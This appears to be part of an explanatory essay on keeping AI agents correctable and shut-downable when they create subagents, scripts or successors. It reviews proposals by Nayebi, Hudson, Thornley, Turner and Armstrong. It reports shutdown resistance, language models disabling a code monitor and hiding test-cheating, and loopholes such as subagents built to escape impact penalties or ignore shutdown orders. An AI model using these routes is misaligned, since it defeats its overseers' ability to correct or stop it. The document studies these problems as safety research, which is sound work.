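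Carey and Everitt also count a system as shut down only when its subagents have stopped. By this definition the engine line must stop too, but somebody still has to decide whether the hobby club is a subagent. They point out that the definition of shutdown has received little attention, although simply switching off an advanced system may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, or useless if it has already passed its work to other agents.

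## Can a rule cover everything the agent builds?

There are three kinds of proposal for covering whatever an agent builds. The first makes new agents inherit the original agent's goals, the second removes the original agent's reasons to build agents that resist correction, and the third limits the effects the original agent may have. Such a rule would be most useful if it worked without anyone having to define the line between tools and agents.

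### Inherited goals

Nayebi gives an agent five goals, in strict order of importance:

1. It waits for a person to approve each action.
2. It leaves people's access to the off switch as it was.
3. It tells people only true things.
4. It avoids actions that change what the world makes possible, especially irreversible ones.
5. It does its task, such as sorting files.

Nayebi separates the goals because of a proof that a single reward can't meet all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set. The agent in the proof gets no reward after shutdown, can rewrite its own rewards, and can get reward from events that people regard as catastrophes. If it only maximizes its total reward, it resists shutdown and rewrites its rewards at the first opportunity.

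Nayebi's agent still adds its five scores into one total, but the weights are far enough apart to preserve the order of priority. Suppose they are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the first score from +1 to −1, a loss of 14 points. The agent could regain at most 13 elsewhere (8 on truthfulness, 3 on caution and 2 on the task), so waiting for approval always scores higher. An agent that lies loses 8 points and can regain at most 5.

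In this model, starting a subagent is a separate action, "spawn", which launches a new process from source code, weights or a prompt. The action therefore covers both a trained model and a copy of the agent's own model with new instructions. Each new process gets the same five goals in the same order and passes them on to anything it launches.

Nayebi's Theorem 3 is about an agent that has learned its five scores imperfectly and plans imperfectly. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an incautious step during *T* rounds:

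P(failure) ≤ ε · *C* · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ<sup>*T*−1</sup>)

ε combines the errors in learning and planning, and *C* shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. The discount factor γ is the value of a point next round relative to a point now.

The bound is loose. Unless designers cap the rewards, the proof works only for an agent that discounts future rewards very heavily. Nayebi puts the upper limit on γ at about one third, but the inequalities seem to require γ to be less than one ninth, because a margin no larger than the weight on caution has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, and that sum is more than four times the weight on caution. Even with γ at one third, the sum in brackets is 29,524 after ten rounds, so the errors must be tiny for the bound to rule anything out.

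The theorem's list of failures includes nothing that a subagent does, which is a bigger gap for the question of what an agent builds. Subagents behave well in this model because "spawn" is defined to give them the right goals. Nayebi's agent never gets the choice between obedient and disobedient software that the indifferent agent had in the machinery case.

The developers of a product like Claude Code could sensibly make this choice for the agent by having the scaffold add the same rules to every subagent it starts. But an agent with a command line can start processes in other ways. Nayebi's examples of ordinary actions include both "write" and "spawn".

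Suppose the sorter writes a short program that sends each doubtful theft file to the office's language model and carries out whatever the model replies. The sorter saves it in a folder of programs that the office computer runs every night. The sorter has only written a file, and the computer starts the process. If "spawn" means only the official way of starting subagents, the new process inherits nothing.

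Designers could instead treat every running program as spawned, since the definition already includes source code. The sorter's checking script would then need all five goals, but a script that compares a file with a list can't pursue any of them. The designers could exempt programs without goals, but they would then have to test whether a program has goals, and that test failed on the sorter's trained model.

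With the nightly program, the first goal protects people, because the sorter also needs approval to write a file. The person who approves it has to notice what the program will do at night.

A version that Nayebi published in February 2026 adds a check on the agent's own goals. The agent loses caution points if its five goals or their weights change, whether it edits them itself or persuades someone else to. The penalty discourages one kind of self-modification but doesn't apply to a program in another folder, which can have any goals while the agent's own stay the same. Nayebi also cautions in this version that the framework is not ready to use on current language models.

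### Testing a subagent before it runs

Nayebi proves that no general test can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave, a result closely related to Rice's theorem. So the office has no general test to rely on if an attacker overwrites a subagent's goals, or if the subagent never inherited them. To see why, take any program *P*, and build an agent that runs *P* and does something forbidden if *P* ever finishes. The agent misbehaves exactly when *P* finishes, so a test that was always right about such agents could also tell which programs finish, and no program can do that. The argument applies to scripts and successors alike, so nobody has to classify what the agent built before using it, but it only shows what testing can't do.

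The exception is when the office asks only about the agent's first *H* steps. It can then run the agent for *H* steps many times and count the failures. Nayebi shows that this takes a manageable amount of computing and can be done without revealing the agent's weights or logs.

The test is less strict than Nayebi's definition of safety, under which an agent must have no chance of misbehaving within *H* steps. It passes an agent if the estimated failure rate, with noise added for privacy, is below one quarter. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 3,000 runs. The runs must also resemble the real job, and they don't cover anything the agent does after step *H*. Such a test may be enough for a script that runs once, but not for a successor that will handle the inbox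 for years.

### Scoring an agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson tries to remove the agent's reasons for resisting correction. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, which Hudson presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, people first give the agent a way to refuse any update at no cost. An update can be a new goal or an order to shut down. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend anything on preventing people from sending updates. The designers then score each action as if the agent had refused, and add a small bonus for accepting:

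*R*<sub>C</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>i</sub>) = *Q*<sub>G</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>) + δ · [*i* = 1]

In this formula, *s* is the situation and *a* is the action, while *i* is 1 if the agent accepts updates during the action and 0 if it refuses them. *Q*<sub>G</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>) is the expected total under the original goal *G* from taking the action and refusing updates. The bonus δ counts only when *i* is 1. The agent picks the action with the highest score now and gives no weight to later scores.

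For example, an agent has to cross a room. A tile on the direct route may send a shutdown request, and a button off to one side disables the tile. The values in this table are invented, and the bonus is 1.

| Action | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight across and refuse updates | 100 | 100 |
| Go straight across and accept updates | 40 | 101 |
| Disable the tile first and refuse updates | 95 | 95 |
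| Disable the tile first and accept updates | 95 | 96 |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses the request. If the designers ban refusal, it disables the tile. With the new scores, it goes straight across and accepts the request, as the designers want.

The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so nothing the action does to the agent's goals can raise that reward. Hudson proves that this removes the agent's incentive to tamper with its goals. The proof doesn't require a list of the actions that count as tampering, but the extension to subagents and successors does.

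### The list of forbidden creations

The extension has two parts. First, the agent can also refuse updates on behalf of everything it has built. Its calculation can then assume that a subagent will keep its goal, so a subagent that accepts updates is worth as much as one that resists them. Second, the designers subtract a penalty from the original score:

*R*<sub>P</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *Q*<sub>G</sub>(*s*, *a*) − δ<sub>P</sub> · [*a* is in *A*<sub>NRC</sub>]

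*A*<sub>NRC</sub> is the set of actions that create an agent without the right property. An agent has that property if it accepts updates and has no incentive to build agents that lack it. The penalty δ<sub>P</sub> exceeds the difference between the best and worst possible scores. The designers then apply the first transformation to this penalized goal.

The change is enough for the construction project. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the penalty is 101. Software that ignores the shutdown button then drops from 100 to −1, so the agent writes software that obeys the button and scores 99.

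According to Hudson's Theorem 3.6, the resulting agent accepts updates, has no incentive to create agents that don't, and, until somebody requests an update, does as well as one that pursues the penalized goal directly. This requires that the rest of the world respond to the agent's actions in the same way whatever its goal is, and that the goal not include its own survival as an end in itself.

The proof is short, because a penalty larger than any possible gain will always keep an agent away from a known set of actions. Finding that set is the difficult part, and *Corrigibility Transformation* assumes the designers already have it. Hudson leaves a full definition of "creating an agent" to later work and suggests a near-term stopgap that covers any action that trains a neural network on a goal that gives it reasons to resist updates.

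The stopgap handles the sorter's small trained model rather well. The model's training rewards it only for the category it gives now, so surviving until tomorrow would earn it no extra reward, and the sorter may train it. A model trained to place as many files as possible over a year would be on the list. The stopgap classifies creations by their training signal, regardless of whether they are tools or agents.

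But the sorter can start a subagent without training anything. It can prompt a second copy of its own model to keep moving files whatever anyone says. It can also run the harmless trained model in a loop with an assignment. Neither action is on the list, although today's agents most often create subagents by starting a model with a prompt.

A broader list would cover more of these cases, but it would also in effect forbid every harmless action on it, because the penalty outweighs any gain. If the list included running any new program, the sorter would have to give up its checking script. Hudson doubts that anyone will find a complete definition but hopes that training can teach a model to recognize the category from examples.

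### What the experiments tested

Hudson tested the basic transformation in two small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles, each of which would shut it down with 90% probability. Only one tile was an official shutdown channel that the agent was supposed to respect. The agent could refuse the official request, and it could disable either tile by pressing a button. With the new scores, agents accepted the official shutdown in 89% or 92% of 64 training runs, depending on the starting conditions, about as often as the signal occurred. Agents trained in any of the other ways accepted it less than 10% of the time. One group could not refuse the official request, and in 62.5% of runs it learned to disable the tile instead, an example of the nearest unblocked strategy.

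In the second world, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make it collect only ripe fruit. With the new scores, the agent kept picking supervised fruit and accepted 95% to 98% of the updates. An ordinary agent rejected about 95% of them. An agent that couldn't reject updates mostly avoided supervised fruit, so it picked fewer ripe fruits.

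Hudson also gave three language models programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that another model would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected an intention to cheat. When they had a command to turn off this monitor, they used it 73% of the time. A prompt that described the transformed goal reduced this to 1%. It also nearly eliminated attempts to hide the cheating, which had occurred in about 17% of cases.

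This last result is weak evidence for the method, because the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to actually do so. It may show only that the models follow explicit instructions. They still cheated on about 92% of the problems, which is by design, because the method changes only how an agent responds to correction.

None of the three experiments tests the extension to subagents. The simulated agents could move and press buttons but not build anything, and each language model wrote a single program.

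### Comparing histories of equal length

Elliott Thornley's proposal removes the incentive differently, by training an agent to have no preference between longer and shorter histories, so that it gains nothing by delaying its shutdown. The agent compares its options only within histories of the same length. Hudson objects that this can hurt performance, and that the agent plans for each length as though that length were certain, even when the agent has only a tiny chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command.

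How the rule applies to subagents depends on whose history the designers measure. Suppose an agent can build a subagent that stops when the agent does or one that carries on alone. If the designers measure only the agent's own history, its length is the same either way, so the rule lets the agent compare the two. If work done after its own shutdown counts at all toward its goal, the subagent that carries on scores higher at every length, so the agent builds that one. If such work doesn't count, the agent builds whichever takes fewer resources.

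The designers could count a subagent's running time as part of the agent's own history. The agent would then have no reason to prefer the subagent that outlasts it, but the designers would again have to say which processes count as subagents.

### A penalty for changing what one could do

A limit on effects seems to avoid the question, since it can apply to scripts and successors alike. One candidate is attainable utility preservation. Alex Turner, who developed it with colleagues, explains on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it begins with a partial goal, such as crossing a room, that doesn't mention breaking things or interfering with others. The designers then subtract a penalty that depends on how much the agent changes its ability to achieve things. In its basic form, the penalty for action *a* in situation *s* is the average, over a set of other goals *R*, of

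|*Q*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*<sub>R</sub> is how well the agent could achieve *R* from then on if it tried, and ∅ means doing nothing. If the sorter obtained an administrator's password, it would be better able to achieve almost any goal, so the penalty would be large even if it never misused the password. Nobody has to list passwords, programs or other sources of power in advance.

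Nayebi's fourth goal is a version of this idea, and Hudson suggests using similar methods alongside the transformation, because an agent could prevent its own shutdown by accident.

In the 2020 post *Appendix*, Armstrong showed how a subagent could get around the penalty. A robot has to reach a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The designers measure the robot's power by its ability to achieve one other goal, standing on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting.

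The robot begins two moves from a glowing square. If each step of delay reduces the value of a goal by a tenth, the red-button goal is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, from there. It would be worth 0.81 from one move closer and 0.66 from one move further away. A heavy enough penalty for either change works as intended so far, because the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a glowing square, and never gains the power.

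Armstrong then lets the robot build a subagent from materials beside it. The robot stays two moves from a glowing square while it works, so its ability doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is finished, the robot does nothing. The penalty compares the robot's action with doing nothing, so it is zero from then on. The subagent walks into the nearest alcove and teleports to the blue button. The robot gains from this plan if walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the subagent.

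The penalty measures what the robot itself could do, so it depends on a boundary between the robot and everything else. The sorter could use the same gap by giving the administrator's password to a subagent that ignores the sorter's orders, which would leave the sorter's own abilities unchanged.

### Which abilities count

The obvious fix is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty. Armstrong's longer post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, explains why this is hard. The designers would have to identify subagents in advance and say what each one could do if it tried. But the agent might build something that can't choose, such as a boulder that rolls past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. A subagent with a fixed program can't turn either, and Armstrong sees no clear difference between being unable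 to turn because of momentum and because of code, so the designers again face the problem of telling a tool from an agent.

However, the penalty applies if the robot can order the subagent to press the red button, because the subagent's position then adds to the robot's own ability. To escape the penalty, the robot has to give up some control over what it builds. This incentive is a problem for anyone who wants a shutdown order to reach subagents, since the robot can't stop a subagent that no longer takes its orders.

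The results depend on which changes the designers penalize and on what they compare the agent with.

| Comparison | What the penalty covers | What the builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing for one step | Any change in its ability | Build a subagent that waits two turns and then does anything |
| Having done nothing from the start | Gains in its ability | Build a subagent that it doesn't control, which may go where the builder can't but may not press the red button |
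| Having done nothing from the start | Losses of its ability | Build a subagent, but only if it can still reach the red button itself or by giving orders |
| Having done nothing from the start | Gains and losses | Build a subagent that keeps the pair's ability at its starting level |

Only the penalty on losses still works fully, and it doesn't limit how much power an agent can gain. Armstrong thinks that a clever agent could usually meet the requirements in the last row, though they are difficult. He also describes an extreme version in which the subagent is a shell around its builder. The shell promises to obey the builder in situations that will never arise, which keeps the builder's measured ability at the right level. Otherwise the shell does as it likes, so the pair is in effect the original agent with fewer restrictions.

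The agent can also reduce the penalty without a subagent. Armstrong makes the more general point that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. In one example, the direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one. A robot that can prevent itself from turning while it walks can take that route without ever becoming able to reach the red button. It has modified itself to get the result that another robot would get by building a subagent, so this rule about effects has the same loophole for both methods.

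In the comments on *Appendix*, Turner agreed that the agent can make its measured power stop tracking its real power, and regarded this as the main open problem for such penalties. He later proposed penalizing gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, rather than other goals. A subagent that kept this measure low would have to stop its builder from achieving more of the builder's goal, which removes much of the reason to build the subagent.

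Armstrong answered that the builder could still do nothing after finishing the subagent and incur no further penalty. The builder could also program the subagent to hold the builder back for one turn, so that finishing the subagent on time looks no more valuable than pausing for a turn. Turner accepted that the comparison with doing nothing was still a weakness but expected somebody to fix it, since earlier objections had turned out to be about details of the design.

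### Approval and resource limits

An office can also control its agents without deciding what counts as part of an agent's self. If a person has to approve every action, it doesn't matter whether the sorter is editing its notes, writing a script or launching a successor. The best policy in Nayebi's model always waits for approval, and much of the policy's safety comes from that waiting.

Such a rule makes the agent less useful. If the sorter and twenty subagents each take 30 actions an hour, somebody has to approve 630 actions an hour, or about one every six seconds, which is too little time to read a new script.

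An agent that behaves well can still cause harm if people approve its plans carelessly. Nayebi proves this with an example in which a person approves every request. Going ahead with the agent's plan is worth −2 to people, and stopping is worth −1. The agent asks permission, tells the truth and takes no incautious steps, but the person still approves the worse option. Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit overall therefore assumes that they refuse whenever stopping would be better, given their evidence.

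The office could ask for fewer approvals by checking results instead of everything the sorter builds. The sorter could write any script, as long as a person approves each batch of files before it leaves the inbox. Checking only a sample would save more time but miss some errors. If 5% of the files in a large batch are in the wrong place, a random sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. This check could also miss a script that does harm without moving files, so the office would need to require approval for other actions too, such as sending data over the network.

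Resource limits work similarly. An operating system can put the sorter and every process it starts into one group, then cap the group's total memory, processor time and running time. Twenty subagents then have to share the resources one would have had. The limit applies to a process because of where it runs, whatever its purpose.

Such limits restrict successors and large subagents most and barely affect scripts. Scripts like the classifying one in SIA's legal task need little computing power. A limit also becomes less restrictive as agents improve. The best scores on PostTrainBench rose sharply during 2026, although the time and hardware allowed stayed the same.

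The sorter must also be unable to get resources from elsewhere. If it can rent a server or use a clerk's account on another machine, what it builds there falls outside the limit. Preventing this means cutting the sorter off from most of the network, which also stops it from doing any work that requires looking something up or contacting anyone.

A limit on the lifetime of what the agent builds would make Nayebi's exception for short periods more useful. Suppose that at the end of each day the office deletes everything the sorter has built. A test that covers one day then covers the whole life of each script and subagent, provided none of them can copy itself elsewhere. The deletion would also end any subagent that had ignored a shutdown order.

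Under daily deletion, the sorter would have to rebuild its tools every morning. In the example of an agent that gains 45 points over 20 steps by building a program, the 45 points are what remains after 15 go into building it. If each day has 20 steps, an agent that keeps its program gains 60 points on every later day, while one that rebuilds it gains 45. Daily deletion removes a quarter of the later gains, but the agent still does much better than if it had built nothing. The office could recover the lost quarter by having somebody read the program once and put it back each morning.
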